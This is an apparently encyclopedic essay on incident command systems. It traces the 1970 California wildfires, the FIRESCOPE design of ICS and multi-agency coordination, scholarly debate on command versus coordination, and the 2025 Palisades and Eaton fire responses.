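# Incident command systems and standing crisis organizations, from wildfires to AI emergencies

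## Why emergencies need an organization agreed in advance

An incident command system is an organization that separate bodies agree in advance to join when an emergency starts. They settle posts, titles, reporting lines and procedures beforehand, so that fire departments, police forces, hospitals and companies need not negotiate them while people are in danger. California firefighters developed the best-known version, the Incident Command System (ICS), in the 1970s, and the US government made it the national standard in 2004. Some governments also keep standing crisis organizations, whose staff, powers and procedures are in place before a crisis begins. It is less clear whether either could cope with an AI emergency, because one might involve several government agencies, rival companies and more than one country at once.

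Most emergencies are small enough for local authorities to handle with their own dispatchers and crews, as the U.S. Fire Administration explains in *Command and Coordination*. A kitchen fire has one chief and one radio channel. But a chemical fire whose smoke drifts over a county line brings in two sheriffs, several fire departments, one or two hospitals, an environmental regulator and the company that owns the chemicals. Each has its own chief, radios, terminology and legal duties, and they have to act together within hours.

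More organizations turn up at a disaster than even professionals tend to expect. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing and Their Applicability in Developing Societies*, cites a Canadian team that counted 346 organizations at a 1990 fire near Nanticoke, Ontario. His own group, the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, counted 68 fire departments at another disaster. He argues that a disaster therefore differs from an accident in kind and not just in size. Strangers have to work together at once, organizations lose some control over their own affairs, and the standard of good work changes. An ambulance crew that rushes every patient to the nearest hospital does well at a car crash. After an explosion with hundreds of casualties, the same approach overwhelms the hospital, and a crew is unlikely to work that out for itself during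 the emergency.

### Command and coordination

Command means giving orders to people who must obey them. Coordination means matching the actions of bodies that cannot order each other.

Suppose a tank car starts leaking chlorine in a rail yard at the edge of a town. The fire chief commands the engine crews, so one radio call is enough to pull a crew back upwind. The chief also wants residents to leave by the north road, but the sheriff has just closed it to keep it free for ambulances. The railway's dispatcher has stopped all traffic, leaving a freight train across the only road south. Each decision was reasonable, but together they trap the residents. The chief can't order the sheriff or the dispatcher to reverse their decisions. Somebody has to notice the conflict, reach the other two people on radios that may not share a channel, explain the problem in words they all understand, and persuade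 one of them to give up something that person's own rules require.

The work of coordination also grows faster than the number of organizations. Among *n* organizations, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might have to reconcile their plans. That makes 45 pairs for ten organizations and 59,685 for the 346 at Nanticoke. Not all of these pairs will need to talk, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. If one of the 346 took charge of the rest, 345 reporting lines would connect them all, which is much of the appeal of a hierarchy. However, most of the 346 have no legal duty to report to anyone else at the scene.

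Coordination often fails for mundane reasons. *Disaster Analysis* (Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes, 1989) studied police and fire departments in eight American disasters, including a plane crash in a town the study calls Trotter. The city and county police there could not talk to each other, so they asked different outside departments for help. At one point one force had more people than it could use while the other was still asking for more, a mismatch that better orders within either force would not have fixed.

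### The vocabulary

Emergency managers have terms for the parts of the problem. The official American definitions come from the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the federal framework that made ICS the national standard and tied preparedness grants to its adoption.

Unity of command is the rule that each person reports to only one superior during the incident. The Federal Emergency Management Agency says in its training material, *NIMS Management Characteristics*, that the rule removes the confusion caused by conflicting instructions. After a train crash in a town that Wenger and his co-authors call Maxwell, police who came from elsewhere to help in effect had two superiors. They followed the one they knew, and when their own commanding officer left, they left too, without telling the Maxwell police.

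Those officers had come under mutual aid agreements, in which one jurisdiction lends crews and equipment to another. Mutual aid worked better in Carbon Hill, another of the eight sites, where outside fire crews covered the rest of the city while the local department fought a factory fire.

Span of control is the number of people or units that one supervisor directs. FEMA considers five the best number but calls it only a guideline, because the right number depends on the task, the hazards and the distances involved. The following calculation assumes a span of exactly five.

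| Responders | Supervisors, lowest layer first | Total supervisors | Layers of supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 + 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 125 | 25 + 5 + 1 | 31 | 3 |
| 625 | 125 + 25 + 5 + 1 | 156 | 4 |

A hierarchy can absorb a large emergency because five times as many responders need only one more layer. But the 625 responders need 156 supervisors, roughly one for every four people doing the work, and someone has to appoint and train them beforehand. It is hard to see how anyone could do that in the first hour. Information also travels slowly through such a structure. If two of the 625 work in different main branches and keep strictly to the chain of command, a message from one to the other, such as news of a closed road, goes up four links to the commander and down four more.

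Unity of command and span of control apply to people who have already accepted the same commander. Agencies that have separate legal authority and will not submit to one another can form a unified command, in which they jointly set one list of objectives and issue one plan while each keeps its own powers. The day after a ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, the U.S. Coast Guard announced a five-member command in *Unified Command, Joint Information Center established for Key Bridge Response 2024* (2024). Four members were public bodies, namely the Coast Guard, the state police and Maryland's environment and transportation authorities. The fifth was Synergy Marine, the private company that managed the ship and had an obvious stake in how the accident looked. Two days later, the Key Bridge Response 2024 Unified Command (2024) also listed the Army Corps of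 Engineers, and a contractor was representing Synergy Marine.

An emergency operations center is an off-site room where officials supply resources, set priorities and deal with other governments. Before Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, Louisiana's center held conference calls with local parishes, federal officials and the Red Cross. After landfall, hundreds of people tried to cram into its 50-person meeting room (Moynihan 2007, *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*).

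Someone also has to activate the crisis organization. An activation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that brings a crisis structure or an emergency power into operation. Under the US National Response Plan of 2004, any disaster or emergency that the president declared automatically became an "Incident of National Significance", and the secretary of homeland security then had to coordinate the federal response, with no further decision needed.

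An after-action review is an official study, done once an emergency is over, of what the responders did and what should change. The review of the 2001 attack on the Pentagon, for instance, urged trainers to draw on real events such as the Oklahoma City bombing as well as on hypothetical ones. These reviews need careful reading because, Quarantelli complains, too many of them defend what the agency did instead of assessing its mistakes. His complaint also matters for later research that relies on the reviews. Moynihan, for example, built his case studies from after-action reports, interviews and testimony.

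### Two accounts of a good response

People who study emergencies disagree about what a good response looks like, and the disagreement goes deeper than the details of an organization chart.

Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, is on the side that favors a prepared hierarchy. He argues that a crisis requires more skills than any single organization has, so it needs a network, but it also requires quick decisions and concerted action, which people usually associate with a hierarchy. ICS meets both needs by placing a temporary hierarchy over the network. The member organizations keep some autonomy but work under a central command for as long as the emergency lasts. Moynihan calls this a "hierarchical network".

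Moynihan does not think an organization chart is enough by itself. A central command takes time to set up, so it is harder to make it work when events move fast, and also as the network of responders grows. It depends on trust between people who have dealt with each other before. ICS also requires loyalty to whoever commands but does not specify who that will be. The organizations on the scene may have to bargain over it, and he expects the whole response to suffer if they cannot agree.

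The rival account comes from disaster sociology, chiefly from Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes, whose research center began field studies in 1963. They hold that in any disaster, groups that planners did not foresee improvise much of the response, and that planners should expect and support this improvisation.

Part of their argument rests on field research, which found that in disasters panic and looting are rare, neighbors begin the search for survivors, and most organizations keep working about as well as before. Quarantelli writes that planners who want strong central authority tend to assume instead that victims will panic, loot or sit waiting for help, and that ordinary organizations will fall apart. If the research is right, much of the command apparatus exists to replace organizations and informal efforts that still work.

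A disaster creates work that is nobody's job on a normal day, such as searching a whole district for survivors, deciding whose names go on the list of the missing, or looking after hundreds of abandoned pets. Quarantelli sorts the groups that take on this work by whether their tasks are new and whether their internal working relationships are new. Police directing traffic are an *established* organization, with old tasks and old relationships. A relief charity that does its usual work with many new volunteers is *expanding*. A building firm that sends its regular crews to haul rubble off survivors is *extending*. Neighbors who form a rescue team on the spot are an *emergent* group, with new tasks and new relationships. After the 1992 gasoline explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, emergent groups did essentially all of the search and rescue. Quarantelli considers it a clear sign of poor management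 when a response tries to involve only established organizations.

He still supports planning, and wants meetings, drills, mutual aid agreements and a single body to coordinate planning for every kind of hazard. But he rejects plans whose main product is a chain of command. "Control is not coordination," he writes, and he dismisses the spread of ICS as a fad.

The main disagreement is probably over whether it is useful to ask who is in charge. Moynihan considers this one of the crucial questions about any response. Quarantelli doubts that it even means much in a disaster, because so many bodies with their own authority must act at once that nobody could command them all. FEMA and Quarantelli also differ over uninvited help. FEMA tells people not to come or send equipment until the responsible authorities ask, because unrequested resources burden the commander. Quarantelli thinks uninvited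 help is certain to arrive and should be planned for. In practice they differ less than this suggests, because he too wants to slow the rush to the scene. He finds that individual volunteers often get in the way, whereas existing clubs and congregations that volunteer as groups are more useful.

Wenger and colleagues grant that ICS is probably effective in forest fires, though they had not studied it in one. Quarantelli also limits his claims to disasters, because he thinks catastrophes need somewhat different management. Practice has mostly not followed these critics. *Principles of best practice strategic crisis management arrangements for catastrophic disasters* (2024), a review by Natural Hazards Research Australia for the country's emergency agency, found that command and control was still the predominant model in Australia, but argued that catastrophes call for something different.

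If the first account is right, responses should go well where everyone accepts one chain of command early and has trained in it, and badly where leaders dispute who is in charge. The structure used for fires should also work for bombings and epidemics with modest changes. If the sociologists are right, whether responders already knew each other should matter more than who is in charge, and people not mentioned in any plan should do much of the useful work. A strict hierarchy should then do worst where tasks are new and nobody is responsible for them. Quarantelli had such cases in mind in 1994 when he told planners to start preparing for disasters in computer operations and for disasters that begin in one place and do their harm far away, as the fallout from Chernobyl did.

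Both accounts are hard to disprove. When a response with a formal hierarchy goes badly, the hierarchy's defenders can say that the people involved never learned to use it. They sometimes have a point. Wenger and colleagues found that for some fire departments, "Incident Command System" meant little more than that someone was in charge. The sociologists can always credit improvisation with whatever went right, because every disaster involves some. Testing either account against a real emergency therefore requires answering four questions.

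1. Who could start the response? If the structure waits for one official's declaration, it does nothing until that official acts, however good the rest of it is.
2. Who decided? This means the person or body whose decisions others followed, who may not be the one named in the plan.
3. Whom did the structure leave out? The answer may be volunteers, a private company, a neighboring government or the only people who understood the hazard.
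4. Had the people in it practiced together? If they had and the response still failed, that counts against the structure. If they had never used it, the failure is weak evidence either way.

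## The 1970 California fires and the design of the Incident Command System

The Incident Command System grew out of a series of wildfires that burned in California from September 22 to October 4, 1970. Southern California had gone six months with almost no rain, and the strong, dry Santa Ana winds of autumn drove the fires out of the brush and into the suburbs. In *FIRESCOPE*, Chase (1980), a Forest Service researcher who had helped design the system, counted 17 major fires, which burned half a million acres, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people.

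Other totals differ, partly because they cover different areas. Wildfire Today gives 773 fires, 576,508 acres and 722 homes, which matches the state report *California Aflame* (Phillips, 1971). That report covers all of California, including a fire on the first day in the hills behind Oakland. The Oakland fire burned only 230 acres, so most of the difference in acreage probably comes from the hundreds of smaller fires and from rounding.

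It is also doubtful that all 722 buildings were homes. Time's *California* counted 400 homes in the south, and a 1973 book quoted in US Deadly Events' *1970 — Sep 22-Oct 4, CA Wildfires (some arson), esp. Laguna Fire* counted 400 homes and 300 other buildings. Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, gives the highest figure, 885 homes. Newspaper death counts ranged from 10 to 13, at least partly because the fires were still burning when the papers reported them.

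The largest was the Laguna Fire, east of San Diego. The 100 Fires Project (2023) dates its start to 6:15 a.m. on September 26, when the wind blew an oak tree onto power lines. The fire covered less than half an acre at 6:42 and 40 acres eight minutes later. Every hand crew had already been sent to other fires, and the wind soon grounded the aircraft. The fire burned 175,425 acres and 382 homes and killed at least eight people. Some reports put the deaths at 16 by including undocumented migrants who had hidden from border authorities in the brush. If those reports are right, 16 is too low a total for all the fires, since US Deadly Events also lists five people who died when a firefighting helicopter crashed near Los Angeles.

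### What went wrong between the agencies

About 70 fire departments and agencies worked on the Laguna Fire. By noon on the first day, according to Wildfire Today, the response had three zones, each under its own Fire Boss, and a general headquarters above them. Fire Boss was the top post in the Large Fire Organization, a structure that veterans of the Second World War had developed for wildfires. *History of ICS*, by the training firm EMSI, says this structure could include several agencies but had no strong means of coordinating them.

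In 1970, several agencies set up separate command posts and camps for the same fire. They used different names for the same equipment and different "ten-codes", the numbers that stand for stock radio messages. Their radios worked on many different frequencies, and heavy traffic clogged the ones they shared. Nobody had a current picture of all the fires in the region, so a department with spare engines had no good way to tell which fire needed them most. Cole describes engines from northern California passing engines from southern California on Interstate 5, each heading to a fire hundreds of miles away when they were needed closer to home.

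Chase and Cole disagree about how bad the response was. Chase calls the cooperation sound and blames the lack of shared information and procedures. Cole, a state fire officer who wrote thirty years later, describes total chaos in which crews did their best work when acting on their own. The story of the passing engines comes from later accounts, not from Chase, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. But Chase and Cole list much the same faults, which no department could have fixed by training its own crews harder.

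### The Riverside laboratory

Congress at first thought the main need was to detect and map fires better. A House appropriations subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research at Riverside, California, and Fort Collins, Colorado. It wanted the Forest Service's Riverside laboratory to work on aircraft that could detect and map fires and send the results directly to commanders. Researchers and fire agencies then analyzed the problem together and concluded that the agencies also needed a way to plan and act jointly on what the maps showed.

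The program was called FIRESCOPE, short for Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies. Its seven partners were the Forest Service, the California Department of Forestry, the state's Office of Emergency Services, the Los Angeles city fire department, and the county fire departments of Los Angeles, Ventura and Santa Barbara. Its contractors included the Aerospace Corporation and the System Development Corporation.

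The designers used systems engineering, which means deciding what the whole system has to achieve and then shaping the parts to serve it, even if some parts work less well individually as a result. At Riverside the aim was to coordinate agencies and divide crews among fires when many burned at once. The designers used this aim to work out what information, radios, posts and procedures the region would need. Chase warned that anyone who adopted only selected parts might not get the expected benefits. The design also favored equipment that was cheap to maintain, because fire chiefs found it easier to win funds for a single purchase than for higher running costs every year.

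The early plans dealt mostly with coordination among fires. According to EMSI, the idea of a new organization for the fireground did not come up until 1972. The designers published it in March 1974 as the Field Command Operations System and renamed it the Incident Command System that June. They kept what had worked in the Large Fire Organization, especially its planning staff.

### One system for a fire and another for the region

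FIRESCOPE produced ICS, which organizes the people at a single fire, and the Multi-Agency Coordination System (MACS), which divides crews and equipment among several fires.

In the design, MACS works through an Operations Coordination Center in Riverside. Dispatchers from each agency tell the center how heavily their crews are committed, and field commanders report each fire's location and movement. When a fire is too large for its own agency and local mutual aid, the request for more help goes to the center. Its staff look for the closest free crews, but the center has no authority of its own to send engines. If requests exceed supply, senior commanders from the main agencies meet there to compare the fires and decide which gets priority, using forecasts of how each will spread and what resources it will need two to six hours ahead.

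In the view of Robert Irwin, who managed the program from 1975, the center ran on its process, and nobody in the room had command authority. Visitors found this hard to believe. Vice President Mondale admired the center in 1980, and five Army colonels came to see it. Each of them took Irwin aside and asked who was really in charge. Irwin told this story to Stambler and Barbera, who recount it in *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems*, and EMSI repeats it.

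FIRESCOPE therefore accommodates both rival accounts of a good response. ICS sets up the temporary hierarchy that Moynihan favors, while MACS is closer to Quarantelli's coordination without control.

The following table matches the faults of 1970 with the design features that addressed them. It draws on Chase, the ICS manual *Operational System Description* (1981), and FIRESCOPE's *A Record of Significant Decisions* (1981).

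| Fault in 1970 | Answer in the design | System |
|---|---|---|
| Several command posts and camps for one fire | One command post and one main base for each incident | ICS |
| Different names for posts and equipment | A common list of terms, with equipment graded by capability | ICS |
| Different radio codes | Plain English on the radio | ICS |
| Too many frequencies, too much traffic | One communications plan for each fire, a stock of shared radios, and a 1980 agreement to lend frequencies | Both |
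| Fires that crossed boundaries | Unified command | ICS |
| Engines that passed each other on the highway | A center that looks for the closest free crews | MACS |
| No common way to rank fires | Senior commanders who set priorities together from the same information | MACS |
| Poor information about the fires | Infrared mapping from aircraft, automatic weather stations and computer forecasts | Both |

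Much of the ICS column cost little. The big purchases were computers, radios and sensors. Chase admits that the researchers did not at first see common terms and a common structure as radical, though by 1980 he thought they might be among the program's more important results.

### Ten years of bargaining and trials

The partners proceeded gradually. In 1974 their representatives signed an agreement outlining MACS. Participants at a policy meeting in August 1975 accepted the term "strike team", meaning a set number of engines or crews of one kind under one leader. In November 1978 the governing board's members signed a commitment to implement ICS. By 1979 the board had ordered a sixth version of its decision-making rules.

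Chase writes that consensus remained "an elusive goal" throughout the research. The agencies accepted the basic concepts but could not agree on the layout of the radio system or on computer standards. The design he published was the researchers' best judgment of what would work, and some partners did not endorse all of it.

The system had its first serious exercise in late 1974, and firefighters used elements of it at a Los Angeles high-rise fire in 1976. The first large wildfire under ICS and MACS, the Pacoima fire of 1978, was a setback. Many responders had to learn the system on the spot. Their agencies did not use it in daily work, and some tried to run the old and new systems side by side. After a few days the commanders went back to the Large Fire Organization. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* mentions only successful uses in its entry for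 1978.

The Los Angeles city department adopted ICS for all its calls that year, so its crews began to practice it every day. The state agencies and other partners formally adopted it in 1980 and were using it fully by 1982, according to FIRESCOPE's *Past, Current and Future Directions* (1988). The Forest Service had led the program from the beginning, yet it set 1985 as the date for using ICS throughout its organization, fifteen years after the fires.

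The Forest Service spent $5 million on the design between 1972 and 1977. In its revised charter, FIRESCOPE (1980) reported another $4.8 million in federal funds for 1978 through 1980 and about $4.3 million from the state and local partners, who gave staff time and equipment as well as cash. The total is roughly $14 million, excluding anything the partners contributed before 1978. Cole puts the economic loss from the 1970 fires at about $233 million.

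Two economic studies examined whether such spending would pay for itself. In 1974 the Stanford Research Institute estimated that the system could cut the combined annual cost of fire protection and fire losses by more than 15 percent, a forecast made before any agency had fought a fire under the new system. In January 1979 the Aerospace Corporation completed a two-volume benefit-cost analysis, according to FIRESCOPE's history of its computer program (1980). From the options in that study, the board chose the capability designed for five major incidents at once. Both organizations were contractors to the program.

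Federal funding ended in 1982. By EMSI's account, ICS was then nearly 90 percent complete and MACS only 40 percent. ICS spread across the country, while MACS remained largely Californian until the federal mandate of 2004. For about two decades, many places had a system for managing a single emergency but not the companion system for dividing scarce resources among several.

### Why the fire agencies could agree

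Each partner agency kept its legal authority and full command inside its own jurisdiction unless it expressly agreed otherwise. Crews on loan generally stayed under their own supervisors, who took direction from the agency responsible for the fire. When a fire crossed a boundary, each agency could keep its own commander as long as the commanders coordinated from a shared command post.

The partners also needed one another repeatedly. Major fires come to Southern California nearly every year, so a department that lends engines one season may have to borrow them the next. Robert Lewin, a former California fire chief, writes in HSToday's *State of Incident Command* that the agencies review, update and sign their cooperative agreements every year. Frequent fires also gave the agencies regular practice, so after the failure at Pacoima they could correct the training and try again within a season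 or two, an opportunity that planners for rare disasters do not have.

It helped that the fire departments did similar work. An engine crew from Ventura knew what an engine crew from Los Angeles did, even if the two departments used different words. Cole reports that law enforcement agencies, by contrast, were often reluctant to follow ICS rules, and that private companies and other bodies outside government could be even harder to bring in.

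The program also let its users make most of the decisions. Apart from basic fiscal and legal limits on the Forest Service, interagency groups decided, because the program's managers wanted the agencies to feel that they owned the result. But the program had only seven partners, while the system covered 260 fire agencies. In 1980 the board declined to add members, reasoning that the state's Office of Emergency Services represented everyone else. Seven partners could probably agree much more easily than 260. Organizations that compete, seldom meet or do different kinds of work would start without most of these advantages, so California's success is weaker evidence for them than for another group of fire departments.

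### The evidence when the system spread

National bodies took up ICS before anyone had measured whether it reduced deaths or losses. Chase thought the complete FIRESCOPE system would not be worth its cost outside its seven counties, and that ICS deserved "further study" for wider use. In 1981 the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which links federal and state fire agencies, accepted a recommendation to develop ICS for the whole country. The National Fire Academy was teaching it by 1983.

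In 2000, Cole found that there was still no comprehensive evaluation of ICS and tried to begin one. Cole surveyed 206 current and former members of California's major incident teams, and 60 percent replied. They rated 16 features of ICS on a ten-point scale, and the lowest-rated feature averaged 6.23. The people who knew the system best clearly valued it, but many of them had spent their careers working within it, and Cole did not compare their results with those of anyone who worked differently.

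The fires of 1993 allow a rough comparison with those of 1970. *California Fire Response* (1994), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 21 major fires in 11 days, which burned 197,000 acres and killed four people. The acreage and death toll were far below those of 1970, but the fires destroyed 1,241 structures, well above the 1970 count. These differences are hard to attribute to ICS because winds and the houses in a fire's path vary, and GAO did not assess the response as a whole. By 1993 California's fire agencies had also spent two decades planning and fighting fires together, so even a clear improvement could have come from either that familiarity or the command structure.

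## How the Incident Command System runs a fire

The first officer to reach a fire, usually the captain of a single engine, commands it until a better-qualified officer arrives and formally takes over. Before American fire departments had such rules, crews arrived in no fixed order and each officer picked a job, according to Steve Ashbrock's *Fireground organization and command*. A 1972 textbook called this habit "free enterprise", and firefighters now call it freelancing.

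On a crew of four, a captain who stands back to command leaves only three people to fight the fire. Many departments therefore let the first captain to arrive choose a "fast attack", which means fighting the fire at once and commanding by radio until the next officer arrives.

### From four people to 435

Suppose a brush fire starts beside a canyon road at 1 p.m. The headcounts below are illustrative. They assume four people per engine and exclude aircraft and bulldozer crews, police, and senior staff's assistants.

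| Time | Engines | Organization | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 p.m. | 1 | The captain commands and does every other job | 4 |
| 1:25 p.m. | 5 | A battalion chief commands five captains | 21 |
| 2:30 p.m. | 20, in four strike teams | Two divisions, an operations chief and a staging manager | 89 |
| 7 p.m. | 100, in 20 strike teams | Two joint commanders, five divisions, four sections and three staff officers | 435 |

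When the battalion chief arrives at 1:25, the captain explains what is burning, where the fire is heading, what each crew is doing and what help is on the way. On a larger fire, this briefing follows a standard form, the ICS 201. The chief then announces the change of command over the radio, and the captain goes back to leading one engine.

An hour later the chief has 20 engines, each with a captain, and cannot direct all the captains alone. The chief splits the fire's edge into two divisions, Alpha and Zulu, each with a supervisor. Each supervisor directs two strike team leaders, who direct five captains each. A division covers a piece of ground, whereas a group does one kind of work, such as defending houses, wherever the work is. New engines wait at a staging area until someone has a job for them.

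The commander fills the other posts only when the fire requires them, and keeps any job not assigned to someone else. An operations chief directs the crews. A planning chief tracks the fire and everyone working on it, and prepares for the next shift. The logistics chief finds food, fuel, radios and places to sleep, while the finance chief records hours and costs, which agencies need when they later bill one another. Separate officers for safety, public information and liaison with other agencies report directly to the commander.

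Late in the afternoon the fire crosses from the city into the county. The county's chief joins the city's in a unified command, but they share one operations chief, who directs the crews from both departments. If the fire then needs a sixth division, the operations chief can group the divisions into branches, each with a director, to keep the span of control near five.

An incident management team is a group trained to fill the senior posts together, so that when a fire grows, no one has to pick a planning chief and a logistics chief from whoever has turned up. At the peak of the 2015 season in the Pacific Northwest, 12,468 people and 21 incident management teams were working on the region's fires, or about 590 people per team, according to the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Incident Command System*.

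### One planning cycle

Everyone works from spoken orders for the first few hours, and later shifts work from a written incident action plan. If the next shift at the canyon fire starts at 7 a.m., the timetable might be as follows.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | The two commanders set objectives, such as keeping the fire west of the canyon road |
| 6 p.m. | At the tactics meeting, the operations and planning chiefs decide what each division will do and how many crews it needs |
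| 8 p.m. | At the planning meeting, logistics, finance and safety staff confirm that they can support the plan |
| Midnight | The commanders sign the plan, which contains the objectives, assignments, radio channels, medical arrangements and a map |
| 6 a.m. | The operations chief briefs the incoming supervisors |
| 7 a.m. | The new shift takes over |

The decisions made at the tactics meeting are 13 hours old when the shift begins, 25 hours old when a 12-hour shift ends, and 37 hours old when a 24-hour shift ends. Shorter shifts keep the plan more current, but planners must write twice as many plans and start each one almost as soon as the previous one takes effect.

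The delay matters little on a fire that burns slowly through timber for three weeks, but it mattered a great deal in the Palisades fire, which started on the western edge of Los Angeles on the morning of January 7, 2025. The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025) gives aerial estimates of 771 acres at 2:11 p.m., 1,261 acres at 3:17 and 2,920 acres at 6:17. By the next evening the fire had passed 17,000 acres. A tactics meeting using the 6:17 map would have planned for about a sixth of the area that had burned by the end of the next day's shift.

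The department's planning team began arriving at the command post at 1:10 p.m., less than three hours into the fire. Within a few hours it had maps, a weather forecast and a list of crews, although the post lacked adequate printers and Wi-Fi and runners had to fetch the maps from elsewhere. The team wrote a plan for January 8 and handed over to a state team that day, which the department thinks went well. But much of the Palisades burned the night before. The operations chief worked more than 18 hours without relief on the first day and ended up mostly answering radio requests.

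Operations chiefs and division supervisors can depart from the plan and move crews mid-shift, and on a fast fire they have to. They must then tell everyone who holds the old plan, over radios that may already be overloaded. How well ICS handles a fast fire therefore depends heavily on what people do when the plan no longer fits.

### What Bigley and Roberts found

ICS has the usual features of a bureaucracy, including standard procedures, specialized jobs, formal rules and a hierarchy. Firefighters use it in some of the least stable conditions anyone works in, although organization theorists had long thought that bureaucracies work efficiently in stable conditions and adapt badly to unstable ones. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in an *Academy of Management Journal* article, tried to explain how one California fire department made a bureaucratic system work in such conditions. Their study was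 inductive, meaning that they built an explanation from what they found about the department's use of ICS rather than testing a hypothesis.

They concluded that the department could do three things that bureaucracies usually find difficult. The most visible was changing its structure during an emergency. Officers added units as a fire grew, moved people between roles, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, even if that person was junior. When an approach failed, they could pull back and reorganize.

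Crews could also improvise, adapting a routine or using a tool in an unplanned way, as long as this served the commander's objectives. This differed from freelancing, in which a crew chose its own objective. Finally, officers worked to maintain a shared picture of events. Each needed to understand their own part of the fire and enough of the rest to see how the parts affected one another.

This is a plausible account of how ICS works when it works well, but it doesn't show that ICS made the department reliable. Bigley and Roberts didn't compare the department with one that fought similar fires without ICS, or with one that used ICS and performed badly. Their subjects had one employer, trained together and used the system regularly. An equally experienced department might have done as well under different rules. The study also provides little evidence about organizations that first meet at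 the emergency, which is the situation ICS is supposed to help with.

### Los Angeles, January 2025

The Los Angeles fires were a harder test of ICS, in the region where it began. The Palisades fire broke out first, and the Eaton fire started that evening in the mountains above Altadena and Pasadena. The table combines figures from the fire department's review, the McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), and Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). Los Angeles County hired both consultants.

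| | Palisades | Eaton |
|---|---|---|
| Start on January 7 | About 10:30 a.m. | About 6:15 p.m. |
| Main fire department at the start | City of Los Angeles | Los Angeles County |
| Did it keep the previous shift on duty? | No | Yes |
| First dispatch | 7 fire companies | 25 engines from three agencies |
| First evacuation order | 12:07 p.m. | 7:26 p.m. |
| Wind grounds all aircraft | 7:45 p.m. | 6:45 p.m. |
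| Buildings destroyed | 6,837 | 9,414 |
| Deaths | 12 | 19 |

Forecasters had warned of the wind for days. On the afternoon of January 6, the city fire department decided which extra crews to call in and where to place them. It could have staffed 40 more engines, along with other vehicles, if it had found another 225 people. Until 2017, its rules said it "shall" staff them on such a day. The department then changed "shall" to "consider" because of tight budgets and staff shortages, and left the choice to one senior chief. Its review found that perceived financial limits had dominated the decision.

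The first dispatch was also too small. The department's standard for that day's fire danger was 27 companies, but dispatchers sent the seven meant for milder weather. The first battalion chief asked for 20 more engines while still on the way, and ten of those had reached the staging area by midday.

These admissions are probably reliable, because the department had reason to leave them out. Firehouse's *Edits to Palisades Fire After-Action Report Raise Questions* (2025) reported that earlier drafts were harsher about the department's leadership and preparedness. When the department released the drafts, its *Palisades After-Action Review Report* (2025) described them as working documents, not final findings.

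It is less clear how much the extra crews would have achieved. The county kept its previous shift on duty, which roughly doubled its available personnel, yet the Eaton fire destroyed more buildings and killed more people than the Palisades fire. The comparison is loose because the Eaton fire began after dark, when many crews were already at the Palisades. But it counts against the idea that staffing alone decided the outcome.

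### Command at the Palisades

The structure expanded roughly as designed. By 11:23 a.m. the city had assigned 37 engines, 20 of which had arrived, along with five battalion chiefs and three more senior chiefs. Commanders set up divisions Alpha and Zulu and up to five groups to defend buildings. In the afternoon the operations chief reorganized the response into branches with more divisions.

Many crews never heard about the reorganization and did not know whom they now reported to. Several chiefs had little or no experience with fires this complex. Some did not know their assigned roles and went back to the work they had done at lower ranks, so important posts stayed empty. Using the full system only on large fires may contribute to this, because few officers get much practice in the senior jobs.

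The choice of locations caused more trouble. The fire threatened all three of the first day's command posts. The staging area was on the residents' evacuation route, at the intersection of Sunset Boulevard and Palisades Drive, and the fire reached it within an hour. Police told drivers to leave their cars and run. The abandoned cars blocked the fire engines, and in the afternoon firefighters brought in a bulldozer to clear the road.

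The shared picture that Bigley and Roberts considered so important broke down too. Dispatchers gave the Palisades crews a radio channel that crews at a fire in Hollywood were already using. Shortly after 7 p.m., dispatchers sent engines to people trapped in an elevator on Sunset Boulevard without realizing that the address was inside the Palisades fire. The engine crews found an apartment building burning and set up their own command, and for some time the Palisades commanders did not know they were there.

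Improvisation had mixed results. City firefighters have a rule called TIER ("take initiative, engage and report") that lets them act without waiting for orders. The Los Angeles Fire Department credits crews who used it with saving many homes and several lives in the first 24 hours, but says that some crews overused it and that their uncoordinated actions did not help the wider effort. Both judgments fit the idea of improvising within limits, because commanders that day often could not tell crews what the limits were.

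The fire and police departments disagree about how well the unified command worked. The fire department lists it among its successes and credits relationships formed before the fire. The Los Angeles Police Department's *2025 Palisades Fire After-Action Report* (2025) calls the departments' coordination poor on the first day. The two departments were at the same command post but set no shared objectives, and police sent officers out based on 911 calls and reports from the field. The fire department complains that for a long time it could not find a police representative who knew how to run a large evacuation.

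Both accounts may be right, because they mostly concern different partners. The fire agencies had similar tactics and a history of working together. The police and fire departments knew each other well from protests and planned events, but had much less practice at disasters. A large wildfire exercise in 2024 had covered only one of the city's four police bureaus, and that bureau did not include the Palisades.

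The police response also shows the difference a prepared team can make. On the first morning, two police captains took command within 15 minutes of each other, and nobody formally recorded the handover. When one of the department's trained management teams took over at 6 a.m. the next day, it received a briefing but found only a basic ICS 201 form, with no record of objectives or where officers had gone. The team brought order to the deployment that day, although senior officers outside the chain of command still tried to give its commander orders. It also had to work with a new state-led command post 20 miles away, which had no internet at first, so staff carried documents there by hand.

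### The evacuation orders

At 11:25 a.m. the Palisades commander asked for an evacuation of the whole area. Dispatchers asked whether this meant an order or a warning, and the commander told them to stand by. Seven minutes later another chief took command and asked for an evacuation order. The city's emergency management department issued it at 12:07 p.m., 98 minutes after the first 911 call. Many residents had already left on their own, without traffic control, and jammed the roads.

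At the Eaton fire, the first county battalion chief to arrive set up a unified command with a Pasadena chief, and within an hour they had about 85 engines, crews and other units. The first evacuation orders covered neighborhoods east of Lake Avenue, which runs through Altadena. Neighborhoods to the west got no order until 3:25 a.m., and LAist reports that all but one of the 19 deaths happened there.

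The final steps before the evacuation alerts went out took more than an hour. At 2:18 a.m. a county firefighter radioed that the fire was moving west. Commanders chose the zones to evacuate, and at about 3 a.m. they gave the list to a county emergency management representative, who passed it to the emergency operations center. Staff there sent the alerts 25 minutes later.

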